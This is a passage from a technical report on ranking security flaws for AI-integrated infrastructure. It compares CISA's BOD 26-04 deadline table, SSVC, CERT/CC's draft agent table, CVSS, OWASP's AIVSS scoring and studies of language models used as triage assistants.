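- *Exploitation*: have attackers used the flaw, has someone published a way to exploit it, or neither?
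- *Exposure*: is the system open to the internet, on a network with some restrictions, or almost out of reach?
- *Automatable*: could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- *Human impact*: is the combined rating for safety and mission low, medium, high or very high?

The answers can combine in 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 72 ways, and each combination leads to one of four actions:

- *Defer*: do nothing for now.
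- *Scheduled*: fix the flaw during normal maintenance.
- *Out-of-cycle*: fix it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- *Immediate*: put all available staff on the fix, and pause normal operations if necessary.

Suppose nobody has exploited the flaw in the generator software or published a way to do so, and an attacker would have to tailor each attack by hand. The machine is not connected to the internet, and the human impact is low. This is the mildest of the 72 combinations, so the action is "defer", even though the flaw has the highest severity rating. At the other extreme, the action is "immediate" when attackers are already using an automated exploit against an internet-facing system whose failure would stop the company's whole mission.

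The rows in between contain judgements, such as how far active exploitation should outweigh a low human impact. An organisation that disagrees with one can change that row and leave the other 71 alone, whereas changing a weight in a scoring formula might change the position of every flaw in the queue.

Infrastructure operators would have to adapt the "immediate" action, because a grid's control room cannot pause normal operations. They could define it as switching the model off within hours, moving to the fallback, and updating the model afterwards.

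### The four questions in BOD 26-04

CISA built a smaller table on the same principle for US federal civilian agencies and attached dates to it. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the deadline for each vulnerability by four questions:

- Is the vulnerable asset publicly exposed?
- Is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attacker gain total control of the asset, or only partial control?

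An agency has to assess its own systems' exposure, while CISA publishes answers to the other three questions. CISA says these answers cover every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at 45.8%. Agencies would have to judge automation and control for the rest themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers, and many of the CVEs without answers may be old, since CISA's publishing programme began in 2024. Even so, a small operator should expect to answer some of these questions without help.

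CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for people who build the directive into software, gives the deadline for all 16 combinations:

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not in KEV | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
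| Exposed, not in KEV | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Exposed, in KEV | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

Netzer (2026), in *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, transcribes the directive's table with the same 16 results.

AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, telling reporters that a vulnerability with three or more of the four attributes must be fixed within three days. This shortcut matches every cell in the table. With fewer than three attributes, the deadline depends on which ones are present. A KEV listing alone means 14 days, exposure or automation alone means 60 days, and total control alone means no fixed deadline.

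"Next upgrade" means the asset's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. That might be two years away for an office laptop, but it may effectively never come for a pump controller that runs for decades. An infrastructure operator that copies the table should therefore set a latest date for this class.

The electricity company's chatbot is exposed, and its flaw is listed in KEV and gives attackers only partial control. The fix is due in three days if attackers can automate the attack, and in 14 if they can't. For the generator software, the fix is due in 60 days if the attack can be automated, and at the next upgrade if it can't. The voltage model has no CVE, so the table doesn't cover it.

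### Deadlines that move

A deadline changes when the answers that set it change. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, by lawyers at Covington, gives the example of removing a system from the internet. In the table, if a flaw is not in KEV but an attacker could automate the attack and take total control, disconnecting the system extends the deadline from three days to 60. Disconnection extends the deadline in six of the eight combinations for exposed systems, and engineers can often do it in minutes.

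The most dangerous KEV flaws, which are automatable and give an attacker total control, must be fixed within three days, with a forensic check, whether or not the server is exposed. If a similar flaw is not automatable, the deadline is three days with a check for an exposed server, and 14 days with no check for one that is not exposed. Disconnecting a server does not remove an intruder who has already got in, so if the server was reachable while attackers were using the flaw, its owner should do the check anyway.

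A deadline can also shorten when CISA adds a flaw to KEV. On 21 October 2026 CISA urged organisations to patch the two PHP flaws, and on 26 October it added them to KEV and gave agencies until 29 October to fix them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP Flaws*. Before the listing, the table's deadline for an exposed web server would have depended on whether attackers could automate the exploit. The security company CrowdStrike thought a universal exploit unlikely, because an attacker has to adapt the published code to each target's version and application. An agency that answered "not automatable" for that reason would have had 14 days. The listing cut this to three days and added the forensic check, although CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack as of 23 October.

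The 14-day deadline was defensible but would still have left the agency badly placed. A team that plans to start on day 10 can find on day five that the deadline has been shortened and only three days are left. It is safer to build and test an update early and use the deadline only to decide when to install it.

Agencies had to update their policies at once and their procedures within 60 days. The full set of deadlines binds them from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive, but the PHP case shows that CISA was already applying the three-day rule to new KEV entries. It applied the rule again in September to a flaw in a Cisco product that controls who can log on to a network. MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround* reports that CISA listed the flaw on the day Cisco published it and that Cisco offered no workaround. Agencies with exposed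 systems had three days to install the update, which was the only way to protect a system that had to stay connected.

### Checking for intruders before patching

The forensic check, or "forensic triage", is a search for signs that someone has already broken in. The table requires it for a KEV flaw that gives total control if the asset is exposed or the attack is automatable. Summaries of the directive often get this wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) extends the check to every KEV flaw that gives total control, including one combination for which the table sets a 14-day deadline but requires no check. Many other accounts mention the check only for flaws that meet all four conditions. An operator following Tenable's version would do some unnecessary work, but one following the narrower version would skip the required check for two combinations in which attackers may already be inside.

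Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended timetable, counted from the moment a flaw enters KEV. Within two hours, staff decide whether the check applies and set up communications that don't depend on the affected network. Within 24 hours, they save evidence, install the patch and begin to contain the affected systems. They analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report on the third.

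Engineers need to save the evidence before installing the patch, because some of it exists only in memory and disappears when the computer shuts down. It is easy to overlook that patching AI serving software normally means restarting it, which can also erase this evidence. Engineers should also compare the model files, prompts and permissions with saved copies. An attacker with total control of the server could have replaced the weights, and the patch would not restore them.

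### CISA's trial and the three-day deadline

Before issuing the directive, CISA tested the table on the vulnerabilities of one unnamed civilian agency. About 1% had to be fixed within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). AFCEA's report attributes the figures to federal agencies in general, but CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* also describes a single large agency.

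If an operator with 5,000 open vulnerabilities had the same mix, 50 would be due in three days, up to 1,950 would be due in 14 or 60 days, and more than 3,000 could wait for an upgrade. That queue would be far easier to manage than one sorted by severity. But an agency with thousands of office computers may have a very different mix from a water company. The trial also counted vulnerabilities rather than hours of work, and a team that might finish 50 patches to web servers in two days could need a year for 50 patches to systems that require a maintenance window.

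People who know the system well disagree on whether three days is realistic. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. Butera responded to such doubts by saying that CISA had discussed the timing with several agencies and rejected a 24-hour deadline so that they could comply. The law firm Wiley Rein called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) and warned that companies might mistake them for a schedule that everyone should follow.

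The evidence so far supports the doubters. CISA's case for the directive cites Verizon's finding that the median time to fix KEV flaws is 43 days. ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* reports that government auditors found 88 of 102 agencies had missed an earlier CISA deadline for cloud security. That deadline covered settings rather than patches, so the comparison is loose. The new directive also lets agencies drop a great deal of less urgent work, which the Verizon figures do not reflect. Results for the first months after 7 December should settle much of this.

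### Where the directive fits AI badly

CISA (2026) recommended the directive's approach to organisations outside government, and FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has aligned its rules with the directive. An infrastructure operator that adopts the table for its AI-integrated systems will face several difficulties.

The most serious problem is that no question covers what the asset controls. The last question covers only how much control an attacker gains over the asset itself. For example, the serving software shared by the generator and voltage models could have a flaw that is automatable and gives total control. If neither server is exposed and the flaw is not in KEV, both servers get the same 60-day deadline, even though people review the generator model's recommendations and nobody reviews the voltage model's settings before they take effect.

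SSVC's table for organisations that run software would separate these two systems by human impact. CISA presumably left human impact out because it differs at every site, whereas CISA can publish answers about a vulnerability once for everybody. Netzer, of the security company Nucleus, advises organisations to add the importance of the affected system themselves. One simple way, offered here as an illustration, is to move a vulnerability up one class if the system's failure could kill someone or cut an essential service before staff could intervene. The voltage server's deadline would then be 14 days, and the generator server's would stay at 60.

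Exposure is also ambiguous for language models. CERT/CC's guide defines an exposed asset as one that untrusted people can access over a public network, wherever the asset is. Tenable's account requires an address that outsiders can reach. The illustrative bank's model has no such address but reads emails from strangers every day, so it is arguably exposed under CERT/CC's definition and clearly not under Tenable's. For a prompt-injection flaw, the bank should treat the model as exposed.

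The definition of partial control has a similar problem. CERT/CC counts a flaw as partial if it gives an attacker only a low chance of total control. Many attacks on language models are unlikely to work on a single try but will probably work after enough tries, so analysts should judge the chance of total control over all the tries an attacker could make before someone noticed.

The table works worst for flaws without a CVE. An engineer who put the drifting voltage model through it would answer "no" to exposure, KEV and automation, because no attacker is involved. The table would then assign the model to "next upgrade", even though the fault has a 79% chance of producing an unsafe setting within a month. This makes the table the wrong tool for safety faults. The company could give them the same classes of deadline, but would have to choose the class from its estimate of harmful events per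 week.

### Objections from specialists in physical systems

Claroty's *Does BOD 26-04 Go Far Enough for CPS Security* makes a broader case against applying the directive to machines. Claroty sells security products for hospitals, factories and utilities, including some that it recommends, such as controls on remote access. Its objections still deserve an answer because most concern facts that operators can check.

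Claroty's first complaint is that some weaknesses may never receive a CVE. Many industrial devices communicate without passwords or encryption because their designers never expected them to join a wider network. An attacker who reaches such a device can send it commands without exploiting any software error. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had a default password or none, and was not separated from other networks. An operator could have met every deadline in BOD 26-04 and still left that equipment open to attack.

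Claroty also argues that OT and medical devices seldom have routine maintenance windows, that manufacturers often require a control system to stay at a particular patch level, and that some equipment outlives its maker's support and can never receive a patch. The supermarket refrigeration controllers described earlier have this last problem. The FDA does not usually have to review changes that only strengthen a medical device's security, although Claroty writes that hospitals need FDA approval for security updates. But hospitals often have to wait for the manufacturer to test and release an update, which can take as long as an FDA review.

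CISA's answers are mostly indirect. According to Wiley Rein, its guidance tells agencies to contact CISA in special cases where a patch would be severely difficult to install, but does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. CISA defends its focus on exposed systems in Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026), saying that attackers inside a network mainly use stolen passwords and weak settings rather than product vulnerabilities. Against these attackers, it recommends stricter settings, separated networks and stronger login checks. In recommending these measures, CISA partly concedes Claroty's point, because patching deadlines do not cover much of what protects old equipment.

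Patrick Miller, an industrial security consultant, argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* that owners who cannot patch their control systems in three days can still control whether those systems are on the internet. The directive's table takes a similar approach to exposure by giving most disconnected systems more time.

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, a group of security companies, wants CISA to write a separate directive for OT. The directive could cover heating, power, water and access-control systems in more than 8,000 federal agency buildings. But Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* points out that it would bind only federal agencies. Private utilities would at most get a better decision table that they could choose to copy.

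### A draft table for AI agents

Unlike the directive, CERT/CC's draft table for AI agents includes a question about what the system can affect. The table is called AIVSS, which is confusing because the security foundation OWASP uses the same name for a numerical score. The draft has three questions, each with three possible answers, and uses SSVC's four actions.

*Exploitation* has the same answers as in SSVC's main table. *Agentic impact level* describes how freely the agent acts. A copilot works under human oversight and is not permitted to run code. A specialist has considerable autonomy in one field and can use powerful tools. A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems, change its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure. *Systemic impact* is contained if a compromise would affect only the agent, one user's data or a minor system. It is significant if a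 compromise would harm a major business function, and critical if it would threaten public safety, critical infrastructure or the organisation's survival.

CERT/CC assigns the 27 combinations as follows:

| Agent and systemic impact | No known exploitation | Public demonstration | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
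| Copilot, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist, contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist, significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
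| Prime mover, critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

A flaw in a broadly autonomous agent that touches critical infrastructure is "immediate" even if nobody has exploited it, while the same flaw in an assistant in the same place is "out-of-cycle". This distinction makes sense as long as people really check the assistant's advice.

The draft would be hard for an infrastructure operator to use. Every combination with critical impact is "out-of-cycle" or "immediate", so no flaw in a system with critical impact could wait for normal maintenance. A power company whose AI-integrated systems mostly affect the grid would find nearly everything in the two most urgent classes, which would give it little help deciding what to fix first. The draft also leaves out exposure, so an agent on an isolated network gets the same action as one that answers the public.

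The agent levels are also hard to apply to the illustrative pump model. It has autonomy in one narrow field, like a specialist, but it interacts with critical infrastructure, which the draft lists as a trait of a prime mover. With no known exploitation and a critical impact, the decision is "out-of-cycle" if the model is a specialist and "immediate" if it is a prime mover. CERT/CC recommends working out the level from several smaller tables instead of judging it directly, which may reduce such disputes.

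The draft's introduction is only a placeholder, and nobody appears to have published a trial of the table. Operators can use the draft's questions, but they have no evidence yet that the actions it lists are the right ones.

### One flaw in both tables

Suppose a flaw in one serving program affects three of the electricity company's systems: a new agent that reroutes power across the region on its own, an assistant that advises the control room, and the public chatbot. Only the chatbot is exposed. An attacker could automate the attack and take total control of the server, but nobody is known to have exploited the flaw or published a demonstration.

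| System | BOD 26-04 | Draft table for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous grid agent | 60 days | Immediate |
| Control-room assistant | 60 days | Out-of-cycle |
| Public chatbot | 3 days | Defer |

The two tables rank the systems in opposite orders. The directive puts the chatbot first because an attacker can reach it today. The draft puts the chatbot last, as a copilot with a contained impact, and puts the grid agent first because a compromise there could black out a region. Neither ranking is wrong for its table's purpose, but the company needs to consider both how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do.

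The results for the three systems differ less once attackers start using the flaw. If CISA adds it to KEV, all three systems need the update within three days, along with a forensic check. In the draft, the grid agent and the assistant are both rated "immediate", and the chatbot rises to "out-of-cycle".

Until then, the company could use the more urgent of the two results for each system. If, for illustration, it treated "immediate" as three days and "out-of-cycle" as 14, the grid agent and the chatbot would be due in three days and the assistant in 14. This approach would put more updates in the urgent class than either table alone. The company might count disconnection or a switch to manual control as meeting the grid agent's three-day deadline, because an update to an autonomous agent needs more testing than three days allow.

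### Consistency, ties and cost

The main advantage of a table is that two engineers who give the same answers get the same deadline, and either can explain it to a manager in one sentence. Under CISA's earlier rules, according to Beardsley, it was "always a little mysterious" when a KEV flaw had an unusually short deadline. Agencies can now see the reason, and they can dispute a particular cell in the table, which is much harder with a formula that has a dozen weights.

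A decision table produces consistent deadlines only if analysts answer its questions consistently. Analysts can reasonably disagree about whether an attack is automatable, as the PHP case shows, and in BOD 26-04 that answer changes the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers. Because AI agents keep making more attacks automatable, an operator should record who gave each answer and when, and recheck every old "no" that keeps a system out of the three-day class.

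Tables also produce ties. If an operator has 50 vulnerabilities due in three days, the table doesn't show which to fix first. Adding questions would split the classes further, but each yes-or-no question doubles the number of rows, and staff would have to answer it for every vulnerability.

The tables also don't account for the time and downtime each update requires. In the example above, the chatbot's patch might take an hour and the grid agent's update 200 hours and a night's outage, yet both are due on the same day. If the company can't do both in time, it can't use the table to choose between them and has to compare the time and downtime instead.

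## Numerical scores and how far rankings agree

Numerical scores can rank flaws that a decision table leaves tied, putting one rated 9.1 before one rated 8.7. This ranking is useful only if the gap between the scores reflects a real difference between the flaws, and if another engineer or scoring scheme would produce the same order.

### What CVSS measures

CVSS version 4 calculates a flaw's base score from 11 ratings. Five cover how hard an attack is, such as whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs an account or has to trick somebody into clicking. Three cover the severity of stolen information, altered information and lost service on the system that contains the flaw, and the last three cover the same damage to other systems. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and anything lower is low.

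The separate answers for other systems are new in version 4 and, according to OWASP, replace a single question in version 3.1 about whether damage could spread. For a flaw in the server that runs the voltage model, an engineer would rate the damage to the server in one set of answers and to connected grid equipment in the other. Separate answers suit AI agents because an attacker who takes over an agent can misuse every system the agent can reach.

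FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns that the score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*). The base score is the same for every owner, so the company's generator software keeps the highest severity rating even on a machine that no outsider can reach.

Operators can adapt the CVSS base score with optional scores that reflect current attacks and their own site. In version 4, these can also account for possible injury to people. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that 59% used CVSS to set priorities, but only 55% used any of the optional scores at work.

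Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable either. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares the version 2 and version 3 scores of 113 vulnerabilities. The average was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3, so it rose from medium to high even though the vulnerabilities were the same. An operator whose scanner reports a mixture of versions should sort each version separately or rescore the vulnerabilities under a single version.

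### How AIVSS adds the agent to the score

OWASP's AIVSS, whose version 0.8 appeared in March 2026, raises a flaw's CVSS version 4 score according to what the affected AI agent can do. In OWASP's example, a database flaw that is dangerous in a passive reporting tool becomes catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. The last two columns below are invented ratings for the company's regional grid agent and its voltage model.

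| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Grid agent | Voltage model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of equipment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Takes structured inputs only | Text prompts directly drive its actions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad sensor or other data drive its decisions | 1 | 0.5 |
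| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak limits | 0.5 | 0 |
| Opacity | Staff can trace every decision | Staff can't tell why it acted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Memory | None | Lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 | 0 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles while running | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other agents | Works alone | Works in a complex group | 1 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can't change itself | Can change its tools or write and run code | 0.5 | 0 |
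| Sum | | | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Two formulas then give the score:

*uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

*AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor*

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if neither has happened. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection, meaning tested measures that hold under real conditions. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 and 1.00, so a flaw that nobody has researched gets nearly the worst values.

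Suppose attackers are using a flaw in the grid agent, and the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0. The uplift is 4.0 × 0.75 × 1.00 = 3.0, so the AIVSS score is 6.0 + 3.0 = 9.0, which is critical. If the company can show that its protection is strong, the score falls to 9.0 × 0.67 = 6.0.

The same flaw in the voltage model gets an uplift of only 1.0 and a score of 7.0, although that model also changes settings without anyone's approval. Most of the factors describe agents built on language models, and all ten count equally, so having a lasting memory adds as much to the score as acting alone. None of the factors covers how many people a failure would harm. AIVSS is therefore reasonable for comparing agents with each other but poor for comparing an agent with a conventional controller.

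### What the formula does to a queue

The CVSS score and uplift can't add up to more than 10, so a finding with strong protection can't score above 6.7, in the upper part of the medium band. With partial protection the maximum is 8.3, which is too low for a critical rating. A flaw that attackers are already using in an agent that controls a region's power would be rated medium if an assessor accepted the protection as strong. Accepting it as strong lowers the grid agent's score by 3.0 points, while changing any of the ten factors by half a point moves the score by 0.2. Someone other than the system's owner should therefore check the mitigation factor first.

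OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the AIVSS score, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole sum and can push the result well below that floor. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 reaches 9.9 in a highly autonomous agent. Strong protection would reduce this to 6.6, while the same flaw in an ordinary server with the same protection would keep its base score of 9.4. OWASP warns that AIVSS and CVSS base scores are not directly comparable, and a company that sorted both in one list would rank the flaw in the protected agent below the same flaw in the server.

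The uplift also shrinks as the CVSS score rises, because it is a share of the distance to 10. With a factor sum of 7.5 and active attacks, the results are:

| CVSS | Uplift | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 9.0 | 0.75 | 9.8 |

The score depends less on the flaw itself as an agent becomes more capable. A seven-point gap in severity has shrunk to less than two points, and at a factor sum of 10, every flaw under attack would score 10.0, however trivial.

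In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, but AIVSS scores are crowded between 7.1 and 10.0, and seven of the ten are rated critical. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equal, so a company with those ten findings would still have seven tied for first.

In one of the infrastructure examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false readings to a water-treatment agent, which shuts off a city's supply. The flaw scores 6.9 on CVSS and 9.2 on AIVSS, and moving it up the queue is surely right. But the CVSS part includes no damage to other systems, even though OWASP's guidance tells assessors to consider everything the agent can reach. An assessor who counted the city's supply as a separate system could start from a different base score.

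When the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the patch. This is good advice, but following it lowers the score only slightly. If the company required a person to approve every action by the grid agent and limited it to read-only tools, the factor sum would fall from 7.5 to 5.5 and the score from 9.0 to 8.2. The finding would still be rated high, even though the agent could no longer reroute power by itself.

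OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protection works. It also says the scores are ordinal, so averaging them is meaningless. However, the formula itself adds and multiplies ordinal ratings, the same weakness that makes the risk priority number unreliable.

Reading the scores by band doesn't remove the problem. If someone had only demonstrated the attack on the grid agent rather than used it, the agent's score would be 8.9 instead of 9.0. Under OWASP's advice, that 0.1 difference would matter more than the difference between 7.0 and 8.9.

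### Four schemes, 600 vulnerabilities

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* tests how far four schemes agree on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates from April to July 2024. Microsoft had given each a CVSS score, and the researchers collected the EPSS scores. A security team answered the SSVC questions and worked out separate results for low, medium and high impact on an organisation's mission. The fourth scheme was the Exploitability Index, a research model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history.

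The researchers divided each scheme's results into categories and calculated *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Kappa never rose above 0.03 between any two schemes. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in all four schemes' top 100.

The kappa figures overstate the disagreement. For CVSS and EPSS, the researchers split each scale into ten equal steps and checked whether a vulnerability fell in the same step on both. Most EPSS scores are close to zero and most CVSS scores are well above the middle, so the steps would rarely match even if both systems ranked every vulnerability in the same order. Comparing the rankings is fairer, and it showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and both EPSS and the Exploitability Index.

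Some disagreement is also useful, since schemes that always agreed would be redundant. CVSS rates severity, EPSS estimates the chance of an attack, and SSVC gives a recommended action. The researchers advise against averaging the scores because the average would represent none of the three. An operator would do better to decide which of these it needs and use the scheme built for it.

Ties may be the larger practical problem. CVSS gave so many vulnerabilities the same score that its "top 20" contained 198. SSVC's contained 279 when the team assumed a high mission impact. With a medium impact, SSVC's three most urgent groups contained 8, 13 and 37 vulnerabilities, which is far more manageable. An infrastructure operator that rates the mission impact of every system as high would lose that benefit.

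Thirteen of the 600 were in the KEV catalog, and CVSS rated 12 of them 7.0 or higher. It also rated more than half of the 600 that high, so the rule would have given the operator over 300 urgent updates to cover 12 exploited flaws. The study included only 13 exploited flaws, all from one supplier, so it can't show which scheme would serve a water company best.

### Whether two assessors give the same score

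Results can differ between schemes for good reasons, but two people who score the same flaw with the same scheme should get the same result. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 participants to score four flaws each with CVSS version 3.1, and focused on three questions that experienced users had called difficult.

For every flaw examined, about 60% of participants said damage could not spread beyond the vulnerable component and 40% said it could. One participant wrote that "if you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". The answer can change a flaw's severity rating. For example, a flaw that lets an ordinary user take complete control of a system over the network scores 8.8 (high) if the damage cannot spread and 9.9 (critical) if it can.

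Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rescored two of their flaws, although nothing about the flaws had changed. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one flaw a different severity rating. In total, 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) were in a different severity band.

These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday work. The researchers chose cases they expected to cause disagreement, and two of the four repeated items were minor weaknesses that some participants didn't regard as vulnerabilities. Version 4 has since replaced the question about spread, though its separate ratings for other systems require a similar judgement.

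Neither experience nor FIRST's training courses made a measurable difference to accuracy, but only 11 participants had taken the course for version 3.1, too few for a fair test. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, and about 30% of participants had never opened them. Organisations can score consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the scores that suppliers and other bodies gave to flaws with identical descriptions, and found little disagreement within Oracle's large set. The electricity company could aim for similar consistency by writing down how it answers the questions that come up every month, with a scored example for each.

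Assessors have even more to disagree about in AIVSS, which takes the CVSS answers and adds ten ratings of the agent and a judgement about its protection. A difference of a few tenths of a point therefore shouldn't decide which of two updates the company does first. If two engineers score each flaw separately, the company can treat two flaws as tied when the engineers' scores for the same flaw differ by more than the gap between the two flaws.

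### Language models as triage assistants

Much of triage is reading notices, which language models do quickly. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of whether they can also answer SSVC's questions. It tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, all now far behind the best models, on 384 real vulnerabilities. It used 12 ways of wording the request, some of which included solved examples, and more than 165,000 requests in all.

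The researchers treated CISA's published answers as correct for three of the questions. The fourth, about the effect on the mission and on people, has no public answer, so they invented a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre to represent high, medium and low impact. Only Gemini reached the correct final action more often than not, with about 22,200 correct results and 11,900 that were too urgent. The models generally did better when requests included solved examples. All four tended to rate flaws as more urgent than CISA's answers implied.

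That tendency to exaggerate is more harmful than random error. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, but constant exaggeration fills the urgent class. Suppose 50 of an operator's 5,000 open flaws are really due to be fixed within three days. If a model wrongly adds 10% of the others, the urgent class grows from 50 to 545.

Newer models still do this to some extent. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) examines how language models score reports from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The reporters have a reason to make their findings sound serious, and unsupported phrases such as "could lead to remote code execution" can raise a model's rating. In one example, a leading model with access to tools inferred that an attacker could take over accounts, which the report hadn't claimed. The effect may be smaller for suppliers' notices, which are usually drier.

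*HARP* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retrieves facts about each vulnerability from a database. A language model with extra training then scores the vulnerability from three viewpoints: general danger, importance to the organisation and effect on users. HARP combines the three scores using a few past cases that the organisation has already ranked, so nobody has to write down the organisation's priorities.

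When the aim was to rank by general importance, 83% of HARP's top choices were correct with the best of three small open models. The same model's top choices were correct 36% of the time when it was simply asked for a ranking, compared with 49% for a conventional ranking program trained on CVSS, EPSS, KEV and similar signals. HARP's lead over the conventional program depends heavily on the model, since its accuracy was only 57% with the weakest of the three. Learning from past cases accounts for a small part of the gain, because giving the three viewpoints equal weight still produced 77%.

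"Correct" here means that HARP's ranking matched that of security staff at NEC, the company behind the research, who had ranked the vulnerabilities by discussion. The test doesn't show whether those experts were right about which flaws attackers would use, or whether following their ranking would prevent harm. HARP also used public records without an operator's own inventory, so it couldn't distinguish a server that runs a chatbot from one that controls voltage.

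Two other systems from 2026 rank by fixed rules, though both sound as if a language model sets the priorities. *Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to read untidy scanner reports and draft repair advice, but a CVSS threshold of 7.0 determines which findings are priorities. The system cut one list from 3,983 findings to 82. That saves a lot of reading time, but it doesn't show whether the right 82 remained.

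The other system is RiskBridge, which combines CVSS, EPSS, KEV, legal deadlines and the hours each patch takes. Sheikh, Khatik and colleagues (2026), in *RiskBridge*, report that it reduced risk by 88%. They measured risk in the system's own units, however, so the result mainly shows that RiskBridge ranks highly what RiskBridge considers risky. One of its formulas is meant to estimate how likely a new flaw is to be exploited soon:

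*0.35 × EPSS + 0.3 × (CVSS ÷ 10) + 0.2 if the flaw is not in KEV + up to 0.15 for being recent*

A brand-new flaw outside KEV therefore starts at 35% before EPSS and CVSS are counted. One published example has a CVSS score of 8.1 and an estimated likelihood of 59.3%, which is exactly 35% plus the 24.3% from CVSS. EPSS, the only part of the formula that forecasts attacks, adds nothing, so an operator should not read such a figure as a probability.

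Among these systems, only RiskBridge comes with an account of a real outcome. At a company with about 4,000 devices and other assets, it ranked one flaw above another that had a very high CVSS score. Within a day of patching the higher-ranked flaw, the company saw two blocked attempts to exploit it. However, the same paper says that the research used only public data, which is hard to reconcile with a company's private network records. Even if the account is accurate, two attempts at one company can't show that the ranking is better in general.

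Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies and concluded that analysts should use language models to gather evidence rather than let them score or rank vulnerabilities on their own. None of the studies tested whether the models' explanations help real analysts. The review also warns that tests on old vulnerabilities may overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the published answers during training.

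The electricity company can run a fairer test itself. It could give a current model 200 notices published after the model's training ended, along with the relevant inventory entries, and file the model's ranking without acting on it. Its engineers would rank the same notices as usual. Six months later, the company could check which flaws attackers had used and which updates had mattered. Any 200 notices would include so few exploited flaws that the company would probably need to pool results with other operators to tell which ranking was better.

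## Allocating limited staff, computing power and outage time

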